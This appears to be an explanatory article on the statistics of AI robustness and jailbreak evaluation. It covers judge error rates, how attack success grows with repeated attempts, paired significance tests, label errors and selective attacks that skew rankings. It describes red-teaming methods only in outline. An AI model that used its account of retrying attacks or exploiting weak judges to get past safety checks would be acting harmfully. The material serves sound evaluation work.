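The gap is also an average over attack methods, whereas a real attacker would use whichever works best. In the MLCommons results, two methods had large effects and one had almost none. Adding more weak methods would shrink the gap without making any model safer. Goel and colleagues say the benchmark is not an assessment of risk.

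### How a judge's errors distort the result

A judge can miss harmful replies (false negatives) or flag harmless ones (false positives). Suppose it misses 20% of harmful replies and flags 10% of harmless ones, and two models each receive 1,000 disguised requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really harmful | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful replies the judge flags | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless replies the judge flags | 90 | 95 |
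| **True success rate of the attack** | **10.0%** | **5.0%** |
| **Measured success rate** | **17.0%** | **13.5%** |

Model B is twice as safe as model A, but the measured rates make the two look similar. More than half of the flagged replies are harmless in both cases. If $r$ is the true rate, $m$ the measured rate, and $FN$ and $FP$ the judge's two error rates, then

$$m = r(1-FN) + (1-r)FP \qquad\text{and so}\qquad r = \frac{m-FP}{1-FN-FP}$$

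For model A, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10, the true rate.

The MLCommons judge made more errors than this. On a test set built with the attack methods, it missed 17.1% of the violating replies and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. It flagged 39.9% of the 39 models' replies to disguised requests. If the same error rates apply, only about 19% of those replies really broke the rules:

$$r = \frac{0.399-0.297}{1-0.171-0.297} = 0.19$$

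The safe rate under attack would then be about 81%, not 60%. The formula gives an impossible negative result for the plain requests, where the judge flagged only 20.1% of replies, so the judge's false positive rate there must have been well below 29.7%. Some of the 19.8-point gap may come from the judge making more false alarms on disguised requests, but working out how much would require its error rates on plain ones.

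Goel and colleagues accept that the judge is not accurate enough for a final version. They argue that grading each model against a reference model compensates for the judge's errors. That works only if the judge's error rate is about the same for every model.

MLCommons published version 0.7 in February 2026, without new scores. Its paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by how they work. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues had not measured the judge's reliability for each type of attack, and they say robustness scores could therefore mislead. The announcement (MLCommons, 2026) also says that this is "not a Benchmark release". Version 1.0 was due in the first quarter of 2026, but the MLCommons product page still lists the 0.5 draft.

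### Are model judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods and used one automatic judge to pick out the harmful replies. People then read 6,642 of the replies it had flagged and rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake, since it also says that most ratings were at the harmless end of the scale.)

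Next, the researchers tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. Many scores were close to that. One widely used judge, from the HarmBench benchmark, was right on 45% of one model's replies to undisguised requests and 58% of another's. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

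The comparison with a coin flip applies only to difficult cases. One judge had already flagged every reply in the test as harmful, so the test leaves out the many plain refusals that judges easily recognise. Accuracy over all replies would be much higher, but a reported success rate counts flagged replies, so accuracy on those matters most. The study also can't estimate how many harmful replies the first judge missed, because it includes only the ones that judge flagged.

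Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The human raters counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that looks for usable information would disagree with them about such replies without making an error.

False positives inflate the measured success rates of attacks that try many times. On one model, an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request appeared to be the most successful. That attack ranked last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed were harmful. This correction is rough, because an attack that produces several flagged replies to a request succeeds if any one of them is harmful.

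ReliableBench is a set of the 41 requests (out of 100) on which judges did best. Their average accuracy on these is still low, at 70%, and the set leaves out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognising.

### How many attempts the adversary gets

In jailbreak tests, the attack success rate is often the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, unlike the rate for classification tasks. It therefore rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

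$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} = 1-0.133 = 0.867$$

or about 87%. The same calculation applies to a judge's false alarms. If a model refuses every request but the judge wrongly flags 2% of refusals, a tester who stops at the first flag will report a success rate of 87%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. An average of 2% could also mean that an attack always works on two requests in 100 and never on the rest, in which case more attempts would not raise the success rate. VentureBeat reports results between these extremes for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Testers therefore have to measure success over 100 attempts directly rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.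 According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reports results for up to 200 attempts and OpenAI for one, so the two companies' figures are not comparable.

Attack success also depends on the number of messages in each conversation. Cisco found that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% over several turns, while the rate against Nova Lite fell by almost 35 points. Other testers measure the adversary's budget in money (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) or in hours of expert work (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*).

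### What a report must state

- Which model acted as judge, with its version and full instructions, and whether partial compliance or a temporary change of answer counted as a failure.
- How often people agreed with the judge, separately for harmful and harmless replies, for plain and disguised requests, and for each type of attack. People need to check some replies that the judge passed as well as some that it flagged. With 200 flagged replies, the margin of error for the share that are really harmful is at most about seven points.
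- How many attempts the adversary had per request, how many messages each attempt could contain, and whether the adversary could see the replies and adapt. Results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are more useful than a single figure.
- When the testing of each request stopped: at the first reply the judge flagged, at the first one a person confirmed, or only after a fixed number of attempts.

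## Comparing models on the same robustness test

Training RoBERTa with the robustness method FreeLB seems to help slightly if models are compared by their AdvGLUE scores, but seems to hurt slightly if they are compared by how far they drop from their GLUE scores. The FreeLB model scored 50.47 on AdvGLUE and ordinary RoBERTa scored 50.21. But the FreeLB model started from a higher GLUE score, 92.28 compared with 91.44, so it dropped 41.81 points while ordinary RoBERTa dropped 41.23.

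Of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, this is the only pair whose order depends on the measure, and neither gap means much. If we treat the samples as independent, the margin of error for the difference in AdvGLUE scores is about 2.4 points. The two models differ much more on individual tasks than on average. The FreeLB model is 16.8 points ahead on RTE but 19.2 points behind on the half of MNLI that uses familiar kinds of text, although both tasks test inference.

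### Accuracy, drop and relative drop

If $c$ is a model's accuracy on the unaltered items and $a$ its accuracy on the changed ones, then

$$\text{absolute drop} = c - a \qquad\qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{c-a}{c}$$

In this invented example, three models label reviews as positive or negative, so guessing would score 50%. Each measure has a different winner, shown in bold.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on changed items | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
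|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | **80%** | 15 points | 15.8% |
| B | 80% | 68% | 12 points | **15.0%** |
| C | 60% | 50% | **10 points** | 16.7% |

Accuracy on the changed items estimates how often a model will be right on similar inputs. A company choosing a model usually needs this number, and here it is higher for model A. It doesn't show whether the changes caused the errors, because a model may do just as badly on the original items.

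The absolute drop is the net number of correct answers lost per 100 items. It measures the effect of the change, but it makes weak models look more robust than they are because they have fewer correct answers to lose. Model C has the smallest drop, but after the change it does no better than random guessing.

The relative drop is the share of a model's correct answers that disappear. This partly allows for a low starting score, but it counts lucky guesses as ability. Model C loses only 17% of its correct answers but all of its advantage over guessing. The retained share subtracts chance first, and gives 67% for A, 60% for B and 0% for C. The relative drop also says little about very accurate models. A fall from 99% to 97% is a relative drop of 2%, but it triples the number of errors. (Effective robustness, by contrast, compares a model with the accuracy that its clean score predicts.)

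A drop in score is easiest to interpret when the tester uses the same items before and after altering them. AdvGLUE's published drops compare clean scores on GLUE's ordinary test data with scores on adversarial items that come from other data.

### Is the lead larger than chance?

On AdvGLUE's 304 RTE items, DeBERTa got 240 right (78.9%) and ALBERT got 222 right (73.0%), a lead of 5.9 points. If each model had answered its own random sample of 304 items, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

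$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.789 \times 0.211}{304} + \frac{0.730 \times 0.270}{304}} = 0.068$$

or 6.8 points. The lead is smaller than this, so it could be due to chance.

But both models answered the *same* items, and an unusually easy selection would have helped them both. A paired test takes this into account by looking at the items that only one of the models got right. Let $f$ be the number that only DeBERTa got right, $b$ the number that only ALBERT got right, and $n$ the total number of items. The margin is then

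$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{f + b - \frac{(f-b)^2}{n}}$$

The published totals give $f - b = 18$, but not $f$ and $b$ separately. If they are 30 and 12, the margin is 4.1 points and DeBERTa's lead is significant. If they are 64 and 46, the margin is 6.7 points, and pairing has hardly reduced it.

McNemar's test, the usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any such item. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would then occur about 0.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for 64 to 46. DeBERTa's 18-item lead is significant at the 5% level if there are no more than about 74 such items.

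The test requires a file showing whether each model was right on each item. Outsiders can't run it on a leaderboard that publishes only averages. This is one reason Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends releasing results for every question. The software described in *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation from such files.

The benefit can be large, especially if each model answers every question several times and the tester averages the results. Sida Wang gives these figures for two models that score around 50% on HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

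| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Readers who have only the models' total scores can use Sida Wang's rule of thumb, based on many benchmarks, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For the RTE comparison, this gives a margin of 4.6 to 5.0 points, so DeBERTa's lead would be just significant. The rule may understate the margin here because it comes from ordinary benchmarks, and models' errors may overlap less on adversarial items.

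### What the margin leaves out

These formulas assume that the items are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much this assumption can matter. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. AdvGLUE has the same problem because several attacks can alter the same original text. Two of its published examples are versions of one question about the population of the Dutch Republic. The tester should therefore group the altered items by their original text.

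The margin also comes from one trained copy of each model. Retraining with a different random seed can change which items a model gets wrong, as happened with the RoBERTa models in AdvGLUE. Testing whether FreeLB is a better training method requires several copies trained with it and several without.

When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. In the safety and ideology applications studied in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), standard errors that left out this uncertainty were 53% to 70% too small.

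Comparing drops takes one more step. For each item $i$, score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and calculate

$$d_i = (c_{A,i} - a_{A,i}) - (c_{B,i} - a_{B,i})$$

where $c$ is the score on the original item and $a$ the score on its changed version. The average of $d_i$ is the difference between the two drops. Its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This is often larger than the standard error for accuracy, because four answers per item contribute noise instead of two.

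A table of ten models also allows 45 pairwise comparisons. As with slices, the tester should choose the important ones in advance or correct for the number of comparisons.

### Wrong labels near the ceiling

More items reduce random error, but they don't help if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-label test are wrong, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to them. A model with true accuracy $p$ then scores

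$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p)$$

because a wrong answer matches a wrong label. A perfect model scores 95%. A model that is really right 99% of the time scores 94.1%, and one that is right 97% of the time scores 92.3%. The weaker model makes three times as many real mistakes, but its measured error rate is only 1.3 times as high (7.7% compared with 5.9%).

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked subsets of 15 older benchmarks for bad questions and labels. They gave each question to several leading models and had people inspect every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, bad questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The rest were real mistakes, some on very easy questions. For example, in a sentence about stirring coffee with a pen, several models said that the "it"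 that "got full of ink" was the pen rather than the coffee. The method misses any question on which all the models agree with a wrong label, so the true number of bad questions may be higher.

Newer, harder tests have the same problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they audited to faults in the benchmarks.

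Published error rates need careful reading too. The share of invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, is probably much lower than the 42% that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives. The report's chart plots Precision@50, which *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines as the share of invalid questions among the 50 that a detection method found most suspicious. The 42% therefore means 21 of those 50 questions, not 42% of the whole benchmark.

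Wrong labels usually distort rankings less than scores, because every model is graded against the same wrong labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a coding benchmark, estimates that treating label errors as independent for each model overstates the noise in the difference between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. But wrong labels can still lower some models' scores more than others. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the official labels of some disputed MNLI items with the majority vote of 100 people, accuracy rose by more than five points on average and by more than ten for some models.

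Wrong labels on automatically altered text can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack changes one word in each of 100 items, and in ten of them the new word changes the correct answer, but the tester keeps the old labels. A model that answers every item correctly scores 90%. A weaker model that ignores the changed words gives the old answers to those ten, which are marked correct, and gets five of the others wrong, so it scores 95%. This might help explain why GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE++'s QQP items.

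### Tests built from one model's mistakes

A test made of one model's errors is unfair to that model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined whether it is also unfair to related models by using each of 18 models to choose difficult items from four datasets.

Phang and colleagues used AFLite, a method that selects existing test items instead of writing new ones. A partly trained copy of the chosen model, called the adversary, turns each item into a list of numbers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on these lists, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats this until few items qualify for removal. Phang and colleagues then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining items.

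Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. The ranking also changed from one adversary to the next. Some of that change is noise, because when nearly all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places.

The evidence of unfairness comes from models tested on items selected using their own base model. Nearly all of these models fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. Noise alone would tend to lower the top models, since they have little room to rise, but it would also raise some of the models in the middle.

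ANLI shows a similar pattern. On rounds 2 and 3, most of the models that Phang and colleagues trained on SNLI and MNLI scored close to chance, while RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, scored well below it. They don't draw a firm conclusion from this because they tested only two of ANLI's target models.

They suggest selecting items with a varied group of adversaries, so that no single model is at a special disadvantage. Using several models doesn't guarantee variety, since AdvGLUE's three target models were all versions of BERT or RoBERTa. They also found that strong adversaries select items whose labels people disagree about, and a varied group doesn't solve that problem.

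Running a fresh attack on each model is fairer. Every attack should start from the same original items and use the same method with the same limit on tries. The altered texts will differ between models, but testers can still run a paired test by comparing whether the attack on each original item fooled each model. Testers should also check a sample of the successful attacks on every model. An attack may need more edits to fool a robust model, and more edits are more likely to change the correct answer, which would make the robust model look worse than it is.

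Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) report results for both approaches in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They altered 285 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU using BAE, which replaces words with others that BERT predicts. Each row of this table is one set of questions, and bold figures show a model's accuracy when the attack targeted that model.

| Attack aimed at | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
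|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | **47%** | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | **52%** | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 69% | **53%** |

Qwen2-7B scores highest on the questions altered to fool either of the other models, but it scores eight points below Llama on those altered to fool Qwen2-7B itself. When each model is tested on the questions altered to fool it, the scores are 47%, 52% and 53%. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, so Qwen2-7B no longer has the clear lead it had on the original questions.

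### Attacks designed to change the ranking

Any unfairness in that table is a side effect. Dubrovsky and colleagues also tried to produce it deliberately, by accepting an edit only if the target model got the question wrong and the other models got it right. Someone could use this method to build an unfair robustness test that makes a competitor's model look fragile.

The test method can change which model scores highest. On the original questions, Qwen2-7B scored 74% and Qwen2-1.5B scored 58%. After a selective attack on Qwen2-7B, it scored 58% and Qwen2-1.5B scored 62%. The four-point gap is within the margin of error, but Qwen2-7B no longer has its 16-point lead. In another experiment, Dubrovsky and colleagues trained a language model to write paraphrases that would mislead Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, while the other two models lost much less.

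The procedure itself causes some of this selectivity. The program discarded edits that hurt the reference models, so their scores could hardly fall. The results don't show how a model that wasn't used to select the edits would perform.

Some of the target's errors may also come from formatting. The attack could edit the instructions as well as the question, and one edit replaced "Answer:" with "note". Each model could write only one token (a word or part of one), and a reply without a valid letter counted as wrong. If an edit made it unclear that the reply should be a letter, a model could lose points even if it had understood the question. Dubrovsky and colleagues describe automatic checks on meaning, but AdvGLUE's crowd workers found that many edits from such attacks were unusable.

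*Brittlebench* found that rankings can change even when nobody is trying to change them, so an odd ranking doesn't prove manipulation. Testers can guard against manipulation by fixing the rule for altering items before seeing any results, publishing all the altered items (including those that no model got wrong), and testing some models that weren't used to select the items. Readers should be suspicious of a test whose makers say how they altered the text but not how they chose which alterations to keep.

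### Dynascore: one number for everything

A user may also care about speed, memory and fairness. Dynaboard, the part of Dynabench that runs submitted models, combines these with performance and robustness in a single number called the Dynascore.

Ma and colleagues measure robustness as the percentage of predictions that stay the same after typos and small paraphrases, and fairness as the percentage that stay the same after changes to names or to words that indicate gender. Speed is the number of examples a model processes per second. They score memory as the amount saved out of 16 GB, so that a higher score is better on every measure.

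To add up such different units, they estimate how much of each measure is worth one point of performance. They rank the models by performance and compare each with the next. On NLI, for example, DeBERTa and RoBERTa differ by 0.88 points in robustness and 0.47 in performance, a ratio of 1.9. The average of these ratios over all neighbouring pairs is the exchange rate $r_M$ for a measure $M$, and

$$\text{Dynascore} = \sum_M w_M \cdot \frac{M}{r_M}$$

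The default weight $w_M$ is 0.5 for performance and 0.125 for each of the other four metrics. Here is the calculation for DeBERTa on NLI, using exchange rates worked out from the published scores.

| Measure | DeBERTa | Exchange rate | Converted | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 69.54 | 1 | 69.54 | 0.5 | 34.77 |
| Examples per second | 7.41 | 4.90 | 1.51 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
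| Memory saved (GB) | 10.29 | 12.02 | 0.86 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Fairness | 91.97 | 5.51 | 16.69 | 0.125 | 2.09 |
| Robustness | 75.70 | 6.48 | 11.68 | 0.125 | 1.46 |
| **Dynascore** | | | | | **38.62** |

The published score is 38.83. Rounding in the published figures may explain some of the difference.

Robustness has little effect on the Dynascore. DeBERTa is 9.3 points more robust than BERT, but this adds less than 0.2 to its Dynascore. The seven NLI models rank in the same order by Dynascore as by performance alone.

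The reason is the exchange rate, about 70% of which comes from a strange comparison between two weak baselines: FastText, a simple and very fast word-based classifier, and a program that always gives the most common label. That program scores 100 for both robustness and fairness because it never changes its answer.

Under the same calculation, a point of fairness is worth about ten times as much on sentiment as on NLI. The program that ignores the text then ranks above FastText (57.94 compared with 57.39), although FastText's accuracy is 17 points higher. Adding a model to the leaderboard can also change the exchange rates, and therefore the scores of the models already there. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against comparing Dynascores between tasks.

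The more basic objection is that which model ranks first depends on the weights. With the default weights, DeBERTa comes first on sentiment and FastText last. When Ma and colleagues divided the weight among accuracy, speed and memory, FastText rose to third, less than 0.6 points behind DeBERTa. With 40% of the weight on accuracy and 60% on speed, FastText would score about 36.7 and DeBERTa about 34.0, even though FastText gets 53% of the items right and DeBERTa gets 76%.

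Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage because an engineer building a small device and a hospital need different models, and Dynaboard lets users set their own weights. That is a good defence of adjustable weights. But most readers of a leaderboard look at the default order, which gives performance half the weight, and nothing in the data shows that this is the correct choice.

Weights are unnecessary when one model beats another on every measure. On sentiment, DeBERTa beats T5 on all five, so no set of weights can put T5 ahead. A buyer can first remove models that are beaten this way, then set minimum requirements, such as 75% accuracy and five examples per second, and choose the most robust model that meets them. Setting the minimums still takes judgment, but they are easier to discuss than how much accuracy a gigabyte is worth.

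### A reporting table

These two tables show an invented comparison of two models on a two-label task. Model A is clearly better on the original items. Its lead on the altered items is within the margin of error, and so is the difference between the two models' drops in score. The first table describes the test.

| About the test | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | Hotel reviews, version 2 |
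| Items | 500 altered reviews, each from a different original |
| Chance accuracy | 50% |
| How the items were altered and selected | One random typo per review; all items kept |
| Models used to make or select items | None |
| Labels checked after alteration | 100 checked, 2 wrong |
| Prompt and number of runs | One prompt (attached), one run |
| Comparisons planned in advance | A with B, on altered items |
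| Item-level results | File attached |

The second gives the results. The margins are 95% margins from a paired calculation.

| Result | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning setting | … | … | |
| Right on original items | 460/500 (92.0%) | 440/500 (88.0%) | +4.0 ± 2.7 points |
| Right on altered items | 390/500 (78.0%) | 380/500 (76.0%) | +2.0 ± 3.3 points |
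| Altered items that only this model got right | 40 | 30 | +10 items |
| Absolute drop | 14.0 points | 12.0 points | +2.0 ± 3.7 points |
| Relative drop | 15.2% | 13.6% | +1.6 points |
| Altered items with no usable answer (counted as wrong) | 3 | 12 | −9 items |
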